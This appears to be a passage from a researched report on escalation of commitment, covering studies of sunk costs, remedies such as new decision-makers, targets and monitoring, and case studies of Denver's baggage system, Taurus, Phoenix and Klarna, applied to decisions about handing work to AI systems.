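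Tantri attributes this to career incentives, not pride or sunk costs. A good profit record helps a retiring chief executive find another job, so those near the end of their term gained by postponing losses, whereas a newcomer would still be in charge when the loans failed. In normal times, old and new chief executives treated weak borrowers alike. During the crisis, newcomers also postponed losses if their bank was so short of capital that admitting the losses could have threatened its survival. Changing the decision-maker may therefore help only when the new person gains by admitting the problem.

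New chief executives can also be too cautious. In *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri (2019) studied 79 CEO retirements at Indian government-owned banks from 2002 onwards. Newcomers raised the money set aside for bad loans, as a share of income, by 8.5% in their first quarter. The increase seems justified, because it predicted later loan problems well. But total lending also fell by 7.04% during the transition year, and not only because newcomers ended loans that their predecessors had kept alive to hide losses. Share prices fell by 1.7% around the announcement of a newcomer's first results. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that the new chief executives did not fully know what they had inherited and cut lending to protect themselves.

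Marius Guenzel, a finance professor at the Wharton School, found evidence that companies hold on to acquisitions longer when they paid more for them. He studied takeovers in which the buyer had promised a fixed number of its own shares. If its share price rose before the deal closed, the buyer paid more in dollars for the same company. His data included 558 observations from 1980 to 2016, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online business journal. Paying more in this way made buyers 8% to 9% less likely to sell the acquired business later. If 20 in 100 buyers would otherwise have sold, about 18 would still do so.

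Guenzel found no such effect in deals with a fixed dollar price, where a change in the share price does not alter the cost. This makes his study some of the best evidence that sunk costs influence large organisations, and the modest size of the effect fits the experiments with real stakes. The effect was concentrated in the years when the chief executive who made the purchase was still in office. Guenzel suggests letting someone else decide whether to sell. However, chief executives don't leave at random, and a successor may sell a business for unrelated reasons.

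There is less evidence from lower down the hierarchy. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested giving the later decision to a different person. They ran the study inside a working organisation because most earlier research had used students, and found only "conditional support" for the method. They also found that lowering the risk of failure did not reduce escalation.

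### When the successor agrees with the first choice

Experiments on preference by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest that bringing in a new decision-maker helps less if that person would have made the same choice. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt found mixed results, so it is also unclear how much passing on responsibility helps by itself.

Sympathy for the first decision-maker may be enough to make a successor put more money into a failing choice. In *Vicarious Entrapment*, Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009) ran three experiments with students who took over a decision that had gone badly. In the first, 55 students inherited Staw's imaginary company from a predecessor called BG and had another $10 million to divide. Those who had tried to imagine BG's thoughts and feelings gave more to BG's failing division than those who had tried to stay objective.

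In the second experiment, 54 students looked at a photograph of a man and wrote about a typical day in his life, either with no further instructions or while trying to see the world through his eyes. They then learned that he had hired someone who had performed poorly, and they set that employee's pay rise and extra holiday. Students who had taken the man's perspective were more generous.

The third experiment used the failing-company scenario again, with 33 economics students. Before deciding, some wrote about a time they had worked with others, and the rest about a time they had worked alone. Those who wrote about working with others invested more in the failing division, even though economics students should know that past spending doesn't matter.

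The differences were large, from about 0.6 to 1 standard deviation, but the groups were very small and the first two results only just reached statistical significance. None of the experiments included the person who had made the original choice, so they don't show that a sympathetic successor is as bad as no successor. Gunia and colleagues argue that successors feel bad about the earlier failure as if it were their own. The third experiment gives only weak evidence for this, because students who had written about teamwork felt neutral rather than bad about themselves on average, while the others felt slightly positive.

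Other research supports changing the decision-maker. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026) summarises two experiments by Lee and colleagues (2024) with 208 people. Participants escalated most when they had set a goal themselves, less when someone had assigned it to them, and least when they had inherited it. Responsibility did not explain the difference.

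Replacing people also has a drawback, because they take their knowledge with them. Norden, Van Doornik and Wang (2025), in *Labor Turnover, Information Production, and Bank Risk*, found that high staff turnover made banks worse at producing information and increased their risk. The damage was greater when turnover left banks with less experienced loan officers.

If these results carry over to AI, a company should give the decision about extending a system to someone who didn't choose it and doesn't work closely with its sponsor. That person would need help from the staff who see the system's errors every day. A new manager hired for their enthusiasm about AI might not judge the system much differently from the previous one.

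### Setting limits in advance

People can explain away a bad result more easily if nobody has said beforehand what would count as bad. Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several remedies in *Deescalation strategies* and found that people put less into a losing course if they had set minimum targets and would have to change course after missing them. Bowen's finding about standards, described earlier, is consistent with this.

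Setting a target may do little to help people back out of a project if missing it has no consequences. In the first of two experiments by Nickel and colleagues, 126 managers with product development experience decided whether to recommend launching an airbag sensor. Their fictional company had already spent €15.68 million on it, and a launch would cost another €3 million.

| Measure | Company's minimum | Forecast for the sensor |
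|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit | €500,000 | €250,000 |
| Yearly sales | €30 million | €21.5 million |
| Market share | 30% | 22.5% |

The sensor missed all three targets, yet 47% of the managers recommended launching it. At the forecast profit, the company would need 12 years to earn back the cost of the launch, unless the forecast already included that cost. The company expected its products to meet the targets but had no rule to end a project that missed them. The experiment did not compare managers with and without targets, so the targets may still have discouraged some managers from recommending a launch.

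A spending limit is another way to force a decision, but it can make people stop too early. Heath (1995) found that people set mental budgets for their projects and tend to quit when the money runs out, even if continuing would pay. For example, a company might budget 100 for a project it expects to bring in 100. After spending 90, it learns that finishing will take another 20. The company should pay the 20 and collect the 100, because it would lose 10 overall by finishing but 90 by stopping.

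Past spending misleads people in this case too, but into quitting rather than continuing. Heath argued that people escalate mainly when they have not set a budget or cannot easily track their spending. Adaptation spending is hard to track because much of it is staff time, so an organisation that budgets only for the licence fee could still be prone to escalate on everything else.

This suggests that an office thinking of letting its AI system settle refunds should first write down the lowest share of correct decisions it will accept and what it will do if the system falls short. When the office reaches a spending limit, it should estimate the remaining costs and benefits again rather than stop automatically. Both suggestions go beyond the experiments, which did not involve AI.

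### Making it easier to admit a mistake

Simonson and Staw found that people escalated less when they expected to be judged on their decision process, and tended to escalate more when they expected to be judged on the outcome. A manager judged only on results may keep a failing project going because a recovery is the only way to avoid blame. Stopping becomes less risky if the manager's bosses instead ask how carefully the manager decided.

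That result has not held up. The replication atlas lists only one attempt to repeat *Deescalation strategies*, a 2021 study by Schulz-Hardt and others, and classes it as failed. They kept their materials and procedure as close as possible to the original but did not find the same effects. They then ran a second experiment that put more pressure on people to justify themselves. The replication was about accountability, so it did not test the finding on minimum targets.

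If people persist to protect their self-image, another option is to make them feel good about something else first. In *The promise and peril of self-affirmation in de-escalation of commitment* (Sivanathan, Molden and colleagues, 2008), people who had affirmed a strength unrelated to the decision escalated less. Those who had affirmed their skill at making decisions escalated more, perhaps because a failed project then threatened their self-image more.

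On this evidence, a company shouldn't rely on written justifications for AI extensions to stop managers from escalating, though it may have other reasons to require them. Sivanathan's result also suggests, more speculatively, that a review of a struggling AI system should not begin by praising the manager's judgement in choosing it.

### Closer monitoring

Managers may be slower to put money into a bad project when others are watching. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) examined real commercial lending decisions in *Banking on commitment*. Monitoring lenders more closely and handing a loan to a different decision-maker both reduced escalation, but some lenders resisted giving their borrowers a worse risk rating.

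Such resistance makes sense if a bad rating brings more supervision or takes the loan out of the lender's control. It also undermines the remedy, because the bank learns less about the loans it most needs to watch. A study of only the supervised loans would miss this problem, since the worst loans might never have reached the supervisors.

People may also change their forecasts when they know that a different person will review the project later. The American Accounting Association describes an experiment in which one superior approved a project's initial funding, and either the same superior or a new one decided whether to continue. Subordinates understated the initial costs more when they expected a new superior. Those who expect to face the same superior again have a reason to forecast honestly, because a good reputation could help them later.

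This side effect could cancel out the benefit of better decisions later. Suppose a project will cost 120 and bring in 100, but a subordinate says it will cost 90. The first superior approves it. By the time the second superior sees the true figure, the company has spent 80. Finishing costs another 40 and brings in 100, so the second superior is right to continue. The company still loses 20, which an honest forecast would have prevented.

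The most useful check on an AI system is probably one that the manager in charge cannot stop. For instance, someone from another department could examine a random sample of the system's replies every month, whatever the manager says about its performance. This is an extrapolation from bank lending, but if scrutiny begins only after a manager reports a problem, managers have a reason not to report one.

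### Describing the choice differently

Psychologists distinguish between a focus on gains, in which people think about what they hope to achieve, and a focus on security, in which they think about duties and avoiding losses. People focused on gains might think less about the money already lost and more about what else it could have been used for. Nickel and colleagues summarise two experiments by Molden and Hui (2011), with 238 people, that support this. People focused on gains escalated less than both those focused on security and a comparison group.

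Thinking about achievements could help a manager leave a half-built project but make it harder to leave one that is nearly done, because finishing is itself an achievement. In two experiments with 342 people, *Disentangling sunk-costs and completion proximity* (Barsky and Zyphur, 2016) found that people focused on gains were more likely to persist when a project was close to completion.

The wording of the options can also affect whether people back out. Feldman and Wong found that people were more willing to continue a failing project when continuing was described as taking action than when stopping was. Two of their experiments also included a description that did not say which option counted as action.

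| Average willingness to continue (0 to 100) | Continuing requires action | Not specified | Stopping requires action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 3 (299 people) | 49.5 | 41.8 | 38.9 |
| Experiment 4, first answer (229 people) | 54.0 | 42.4 | 46.5 |
| Experiment 4, after imagining success and failure | 54.3 | 46.8 | 44.0 |

Describing stopping as an action made little difference compared with the neutral version, and none of the gaps between the last two columns was statistically significant. Most people given the neutral version assumed the project would continue if they did nothing, so they may already have seen stopping as the active choice. The practical lesson is to avoid presenting "continue" as the bold option, which seems to have raised the scores in the first column.

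The appeal of rescuing the project might explain part of this. Participants in the fourth experiment rated how likely they were to feel joy if they continued and the project succeeded. The average rating was 90.7 when continuing required action and 80.1 when it did not.

These experiments can't show whether automatic renewal helps organisations withdraw. Participants had to answer, and even those told that the project would continue unless they acted were thinking about it. A busy manager may never look at a contract that renews itself.

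The same preference for action could make it tempting to extend a disappointing AI system. A proposal could make the extension less appealing by also listing other active steps, such as fixing the present system or returning part of its work to staff. This assumes that the framing effect carries over from ending a project to starting a new task, which nobody has shown.

### Learning from earlier mistakes

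Experience may teach managers to stop sooner if they once persisted too long, but those who quit too soon and then saw a competitor succeed may decide never to do that again. Nickel and colleagues compared these two kinds of experience.

Before deciding whether to fund the airbag sensor, managers in the first experiment read about a brake sensor they had supposedly handled earlier. Half read that they had recommended launching it and that it had failed. The others read that they had advised caution and that a competitor had then succeeded with a similar product. The managers who read that they had advised caution were 1.2 points more willing to fund the airbag sensor on an 11-point scale, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, though the estimate was imprecise.

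In the second experiment, 176 managers made the first mistake themselves. They chose between launching a self-repairing concrete, worth an estimated $1.16 million, and selling the technology for $1.10 million, and either way they learned that they had chosen wrongly. They then returned to an adhesive project whose prospects had worsened. Continuing was now worth $1.17 million, while selling would bring $1.8 million immediately.

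Selling was clearly better, but 64% of the managers recommended continuing, at a cost of $630,000. The experiment may exaggerate how common this choice is, because the researchers excluded 24 people who turned down the adhesive when it still looked good. People who had given up on the concrete too soon were 0.7 points more willing to continue than those who had wrongly launched it.

This second result is less certain than the first. The managers' own decisions determined which group they were in, and the difference between groups appears in an analysis that adjusts for their willingness to take risks and knowledge of the industry. Without adjustment, the correlation between the type of mistake and later persistence was only 0.06.

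Neither experiment included managers with no earlier mistake, so we can't tell whether quitting too soon made people more persistent, persisting too long made them less persistent, or both. But Nickel and colleagues cite two experiments with 121 people in which Ku (2008) found that regret over one escalation reduced escalation in a later task.

Regret seems to matter, since managers who expected to regret stopping were more willing to continue, and those who expected to regret continuing were less willing. On average, the type of earlier mistake did not reliably change either kind of regret, but it did in certain groups. For example, among managers with a strong focus on gains, those who had quit too soon expected more regret about stopping again. These group findings need repeating because they come from dividing a sample of 176 people.

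Nickel and colleagues recommend that organisations record both the projects they continued too long and the ones they quit too soon. Without deliberate effort, the second kind will be underrecorded, because an abandoned project stops producing results. Companies often learn that they quit too soon only when a competitor succeeds.

This problem could be especially common with AI. A company that dropped a trial in 2025 may have since seen a rival succeed with a newer model and now be reluctant to drop anything. It could check for both mistakes by occasionally testing a current system on old cases from tasks it decided not to hand over. If the system still does badly, the refusal was probably right. If it does well, the company can reconsider that task on the new evidence, without treating the missed opportunity as a reason to persist elsewhere. This is again only a suggestion, since the experiments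 involved sensors, concrete and glue rather than AI.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Main evidence in favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Put someone else in charge | Staw and colleagues: more write-offs after executives left 132 California banks. Tantri: 28.9% fewer new loans to weak firms in a crisis | Successors may share the first chooser's view, or cut good business too |
| Set minimum targets | Simonson and Staw: less money for a losing course | Little direct evidence, and 47% of managers in one experiment continued despite missing every target |
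| Set a budget | Heath: people tend to stop when they reach it | They may stop even when finishing would pay |
| Judge managers by how they decide | Simonson and Staw: less escalation | A close replication failed |
| Affirm people's other strengths | Sivanathan and colleagues: less escalation | Affirming their decision-making skill had the opposite effect |
| Monitor more closely | McNamara and colleagues: less escalation in real lending | Some lenders resisted admitting that loans had become riskier |
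| Focus on gains | Molden and Hui: less escalation among 238 people | May increase persistence near completion |
| Avoid presenting "continue" as the action | Feldman and Wong: a difference of 0.37 of a standard deviation | One imaginary scenario, and little gain over a neutral description |
| Learn from earlier mistakes | Ku: regret over one escalation reduced the next | Nickel and colleagues: managers who had quit too soon persisted more than those who had persisted too long |

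## What has backing out cost in practice?

Backing out has been easier when the old way of working was still available. Denver's new airport could replace a failed baggage system with ordinary carts, and the London Stock Exchange could cancel a new settlement system because the old one still worked. Canada's government cut about 1,200 payroll jobs before its new pay system worked, and it is still dealing with the consequences ten years after the launch. None of these systems was AI. The payments company Klarna reversed a policy on AI, but the change was smaller than the headlines suggested, and Klarna has kept extending its use of AI.

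### Denver's automated baggage system

Montealegre and Keil's *De-escalating Information Technology Projects* (2000) divides Denver International Airport's withdrawal from an automated baggage system into four stages: recognising the problem, re-examining the course of action, finding an alternative and managing the exit. *Cutting Your Losses*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes what happened at each stage.

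The airport's planners at first expected each airline to handle its own bags. In April 1992, more than two years into construction, the city signed a $175.6 million contract with BAE Automated Systems for a single system serving 20 airlines. About 3,100 computer-controlled carts were meant to carry any bag to any part of the airport within 15 minutes.

Denver's new airport missed its opening date of October 1993, at first because of construction problems and then because of the baggage system. In April 1994 the city invited reporters to watch a test with 7,000 bags. So much went wrong that staff had to stop the test, and the reporters saw clothes in piles under the tracks. Mayor Wellington Webb postponed the opening indefinitely. He had recognised the problem but was still committed to the system, and said the airport would not open until he had seen it work.

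The cost of delay changed Webb's mind. The city had to repay the bonds that had paid for the airport, and each day without an opening cost it about $1 million. Officials stopped asking how to fix the baggage system and asked how to open the airport as soon as possible. That was a much easier problem, because people could move bags with carts and propane-powered tugs. An outside consultant's support made this old-fashioned method respectable. MIT Sloan Management Review cites a *Denver Post* report of 5 August 1994 that Webb had ordered a backup system.

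Backing out took longer because Webb had not prepared the airlines for it. United, which had hired BAE to automate its concourse before the city became involved, tried to block the change. After negotiations, United kept a reduced version of the automated system for its concourse, and the other two concourses used carts. City officials blamed BAE for the failure and called the carts a temporary backup, so they never had to admit that the original decision was a mistake.

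The airport opened in late February 1995, 16 months late and almost $2 billion over budget. Going back to carts accounted for less than half of the overrun, which also included construction problems and the cost of waiting for a system that didn't work. At $1 million a day, the three to four months between the failed test and the report of a backup cost roughly $100 million to $125 million, more than half the value of the baggage contract. The city could not have avoided all of that cost, since it needed some time to choose a replacement.

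Denver also had an advantage that many organisations using AI will lack. The airport had not yet opened, so the city had no working service to rebuild and no former staff to replace.

### What set off withdrawal from other computer projects

Keil and Robey (1999) point out in *Turning Around Troubled Software Projects* that managers can't redirect a failing project until they recognise that it has problems. But recognising the problems is not always enough. Peter Rawlins, who became chief executive of the London Stock Exchange in November 1989, says he doubted its Taurus project from the moment he arrived, but he didn't cancel it until more than three years later.

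Taurus was meant to replace the paper the exchange used to settle share trades (transfer shares and money between buyers and sellers). In 1986 the exchange expected the project to take three years and cost £6 million. The project stalled, and when the exchange relaunched it in late 1989, the estimate was £50 million.

Rawlins was slower to act than many of the new bank executives described earlier. The exchange had hired him to restructure the organisation, and colleagues told him that Taurus was well managed. The project already had a budget, monitoring committees and a full-time partner from the consulting firm Coopers & Lybrand to oversee it. In August 1991 Coopers reviewed the project and concluded that it was still feasible but would finish a year late.

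By mid-1992 the exchange had spent £14 million adapting half of a software package that it had expected to adapt in full for £1 million. Newspapers and securities firms began to doubt that Taurus would ever appear. That autumn, Rawlins refused a request for more staff and asked another firm, Andersen Consulting, for a report. Andersen told him in December that the design was still incomplete and that the project needed three more years.

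Before taking this to the board, Rawlins asked a senior Coopers partner to investigate too, because he expected the board to trust Coopers over Andersen. The partner largely agreed with Andersen. Rawlins also had his staff work out what would happen if the exchange stopped the project at once. He then spoke privately to the leading people in the industry, recommended cancellation in March 1993 and offered to take the blame. He resigned on the day of the announcement.

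The exchange had spent more than £80 million on Taurus, and securities firms in London had spent an estimated £400 million getting their own systems ready for it. Very little of the firms' spending would have appeared in the exchange's accounts. An organisation deciding whether to drop an AI system could similarly overlook what its customers and suppliers have spent on adapting to the system. That money is sunk, but those firms may also face new costs if the organisation drops it.

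Going back to the old methods was cheap by comparison, because the exchange had never stopped using them. An older system called Talisman still worked out who owed what, and staff still settled trades on paper. Rawlins described Talisman to the board as archaic but "cheap, cheerful, and it bloody well works". The Bank of England later took over the work on settlement and developed a simpler system called Crest.

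California's project to build a child support system also ended after outsiders criticised it. In January 1997 an independent firm concluded that the state would probably never solve the project's problems. In April a state assembly committee asked how bad a project had to become before officials would consider stopping it. The state's chief information officer cancelled it in November. An estimate in MIT Sloan Management Review puts the final cost at up to $345 million, more than four times the value of the original contract.

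### Canada's Phoenix pay system

Phoenix was commercial payroll software, not AI, and IBM and the Canadian government had customised it. It is relevant here because experienced staff left before the software worked, which could also happen when an organisation hands work to AI.

The government began the project in 2009 to replace a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 people in 101 departments and agencies. It also moved the payroll work of 46 of them to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017), the two changes cost 310 million Canadian dollars and were supposed to save $70 million a year. (All amounts in this case are in Canadian dollars.)

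Most of the saving was to come from employing fewer pay advisers, the specialists who enter changes to people's pay and correct mistakes. Between 2012 and early 2016, the 46 organisations cut about 1,200 adviser positions. The new centre in Miramichi had 460 advisers and 90 support staff. Many of the old advisers did not move there, so many of the centre's advisers had never done the job.

The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) shows how much the plan depended on software nobody had yet used.

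| | Employee files per adviser |
|---|---|
| Before the move to Miramichi | 184 |
| Expected after the move, with the old software | 200 |
| Actual in July 2015, with the old software | about 150 |
| Expected with Phoenix | 400 |

By July 2015, managers knew that the new advisers were handling a quarter fewer files than planned. They did not hire more people or lower their expectations of Phoenix, and they then doubled the number of files at the centre.

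In 2012, IBM estimated that the software would cost $274 million to build and introduce, but the approved budget was $155 million. The three executives in charge removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the one that handled back pay, rather than ask for more money. In June 2015 they cancelled a trial with one department because the software had serious defects and they could not reschedule the trial without delaying the launch.

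The consulting firm Gartner warned in February 2016 that Phoenix might not pay people correctly. It recommended starting with a few departments that had simple payrolls and running the old system alongside the new one. Fourteen departments and agencies had already raised serious concerns. The executives launched Phoenix anyway, in 34 organisations in February and in the other 67 in April.

By then, the job cuts had become an argument for going ahead. In January, officials had told the heads of other departments that a delay would be risky, partly because the government lacked the pay advisers and money to keep the old system running. Keeping it running was a legitimate future cost, but the government had created much of that cost by cutting the advisers first. The auditors concluded that launching was still unreasonable, given what the executives knew. They found that the executives had put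 the schedule and budget first, but the auditors did not identify a wish to recover past spending as a cause.

### What it cost to repair Phoenix

The number of unprocessed pay requests at the Miramichi centre rose from 95,600 just before the launch to 494,500 in June 2017. About half of the employees in a sample had an error in their pay that April. The responsible department took four months to recognise that the problems were serious and about a year more to understand them better.

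By 2017, the government had added, or planned to add, close to 1,400 people to deal with pay problems, more than the positions it had cut. It expected to spend $540 million on repairs over three years, almost eight times the annual savings it had hoped for. The Auditor General of Canada thought even this was too low, because it did not include the cost of making Phoenix work as intended.

Losing experienced staff was only one cause. The auditors examined two organisations that had kept their own advisers, and both still struggled to give Phoenix accurate information on time. Phoenix lacked functions that experienced advisers could not supply, and every organisation had to change its procedures to suit it.

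Some organisations limited their exposure to Phoenix by keeping older systems. Statistics Canada paid its temporary census workers through its existing system instead of Phoenix. The prison service adapted its existing shift-work system to send data to Phoenix.

Recovery can be expensive even when an organisation recognises the problem quickly. Queensland Health, a government department in Australia, introduced a faulty payroll system in 2010 and had a comprehensive repair plan within four months. It still spent more than $1.2 billion on the recovery and was dealing with related problems eight years later.

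Canada did not confirm until May 2025, nine years after launching Phoenix, that it would replace the system with Dayforce, another commercial system. The government's early estimate for Dayforce is more than $4.2 billion, excluding what departments will spend on the move, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government’s new pay system*. Auditor General Karen Hogan called the estimate "rough" and expects the real cost to be higher, Global News reports. But Dayforce will also replace more than 30 personnel systems, so the estimate covers more than replacing Phoenix.

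Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department responsible for Phoenix, says in *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026) that the backlog has fallen by 65% since its peak in January 2018. In March 2026, 206,000 transactions were still waiting, 92,000 of them for more than a year. The first three organisations should move to Dayforce in 2027–28.

The department blames the failure on underestimating how hard it would be to change the staff and the software at the same time. This time it plans to move organisations over in phases. Although it is abandoning the failed system, it is not going back to the old arrangement. It already processes about a quarter of pay transactions automatically, and it plans to use AI to automate more.

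### Klarna's return to human customer service

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, introduced a customer service chatbot built with OpenAI's technology. In February 2024 it announced that the chatbot had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the total, and was doing the work of 700 people. The financial news site Finextra reports that Klarna had reduced its workforce from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year by not replacing people who left. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, hoped to reduce it further, to 2,000.

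In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and had ended up with "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to speak to a person. But *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that the new scheme had started with two freelance agents. Klarna was still not replacing employees who left, and a spokesperson said it was "very much still AI-first".

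A Klarna spokesperson told the trade publication CX Dive that the chatbot still handled two-thirds of customer inquiries, the same share as in its first month. Siemiatkowski hoped that the new freelancers would eventually replace thousands of outsourced workers, so the change could improve human service without adding people. He later said that it would not necessarily lead to mass rehiring, according to ITPro.

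Klarna has since extended its use of AI. According to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, the company estimated by early 2026 that its chatbot did the work of more than 850 full-time agents, up from 700. In its results for the end of 2025, Klarna reported that headcount had fallen by 49% in three years while revenue doubled, and partly credited AI. These are the company's own measures, and it has an interest in looking efficient to investors. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) announced a new AI assistant in November that can shop and make bookings for customers.

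So Klarna partly reversed one policy, on customers' access to a person, without reducing its overall use of AI. That may have been the right decision. If a chatbot answers simple questions well and difficult ones badly, a company should send only the difficult ones to people.

The reversal was also easy because Klarna had never closed its human service. Thousands of outsourced agents still worked for it, and the chatbot already passed some customers on to people. Siemiatkowski did not have to admit complete failure, either. Klarna's spokesperson described the change as taking its AI strategy to "the next level", much as Denver's officials had called their carts a backup. Siemiatkowski had been one of the most enthusiastic public supporters of replacing people with AI, and his reversal shows that the person who made the first decision can sometimes change it.

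McDonald's withdrew more completely from a single task, taking drive-through orders. Ivanova reports that the company tried an AI system for three years and then stopped using it. The system's mistakes included adding bacon to ice cream and ordering 260 Chicken McNuggets for one customer. Customers and staff could see such errors immediately.

### Did keeping the old way make withdrawal faster?

| Case | What remained of the old way | What set off the change | Time to decide | Known costs |
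|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | Carts, which needed no new technology | A failed public test and the cost of delay | Three to four months after the test | Airport almost $2 billion over budget, for several reasons |
| Taurus | The older system and paper procedures, both still in use | Doubts in the press and the industry, then a critical review | Five months after Rawlins commissioned the review | Over £80 million for the exchange and an estimated £400 million for other firms |
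| Phoenix | Some advisers, after about 1,200 positions had gone | Pay errors after the launch | Nine years from the launch to confirming a replacement | C$540 million planned for three years of repairs, and over C$4.2 billion for the replacement |
| Klarna | Outsourced agents who still answered customers | The chief executive's concern about quality | 15 months after it announced the chatbot's first results | A pilot that began with two freelancers |

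Canada lost the most experienced staff and took the longest to choose a way out, which fits the idea that keeping staff and procedures makes withdrawal easier. But the four cases differ in other ways. Denver and London stopped before their new systems were in full use, whereas Canada had to keep paying its employees throughout. Klarna kept its chatbot, so it had much less to undo.

Taurus also shows that having a working alternative doesn't ensure that people use it promptly. The exchange had its old methods the whole time, yet Rawlins waited more than three years. Keeping them made backing out cheap, but it took outside doubts and a critical report to persuade him to do it.

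Keeping an alternative costs money as well. In early 2026, Canada shortened its move to Dayforce by about three years, partly to avoid the expense of running two pay systems at once. Whether a company should pay for a fallback depends on how likely it is to need one. Suppose an office could spend $30,000 a year to keep two people in practice at settling refund claims, and rebuilding that skill from nothing would cost $400,000. If there is a 10% chance each year that the office will need to take the task back, keeping the skill avoids an average of $40,000 a year in rebuilding costs, so it is worth paying for. At a 5% chance, it avoids an average of $20,000 a year, which is less than the $30,000 spent.

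### Outside pressure and internal review

In Denver, London and California, outside pressure preceded the decision to withdraw. Reporters watched Denver's bags get misrouted, and securities firms in London depended on a system that was repeatedly delayed. Such pressure is less likely when a company uses AI for internal work that customers never see, so its managers may have to rely on their own reviews.

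Reviews helped when the reviewers were independent of the project. Coopers was helping to run the London Stock Exchange's Taurus project when it judged the project feasible in 1991. Andersen, an independent reviewer, found in 1992 that the design was unfinished. The project had also deteriorated between the two reviews, so independence may not explain the whole difference.

Canada is a clearer example. The government hired S.i. Systems to check whether Phoenix was ready. The Phoenix executives helped write the interview questions and approved the list of interviewees, all of whom worked on the project. The reviewers concluded that Phoenix was ready, even though they had recorded serious concerns about security and the lack of tested backup plans. Gartner, which worked for a different part of the government, reached a much more negative conclusion. But the Phoenix executives did not consider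 its findings before the launch or tell their deputy minister about the main risks.

An independent review is therefore of little use if its findings go only to the people who want to continue. For a handover to AI, the reviewer could report directly to someone who did not propose the handover and has the power to stop it. This is an inference from cases that did not involve AI.

### The reversals that nobody hears about

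Publicised reversals are a selected sample. Reporters covered Klarna's because the company had boasted about replacing people, and the Auditor General investigated Phoenix because it had underpaid or overpaid tens of thousands of people. An office that quietly returns refund processing to its staff after a bad month with an AI system would attract no attention. If most reversals are like that, the famous cases make backing out look more expensive than it usually is.

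The bias can also run in the opposite direction. Some organisations may want to withdraw but find it too difficult because the people who knew the work have gone. These organisations have no reversal to report, so a list of successful withdrawals leaves out the cases where going back would have been hardest.

Four cases are also too few to show how much keeping staff or procedures reduces the cost of backing out. To estimate that, researchers would have to choose a group of handovers before the outcomes were known, record which staff and procedures each organisation kept, and follow every handover, including those that never made the news.
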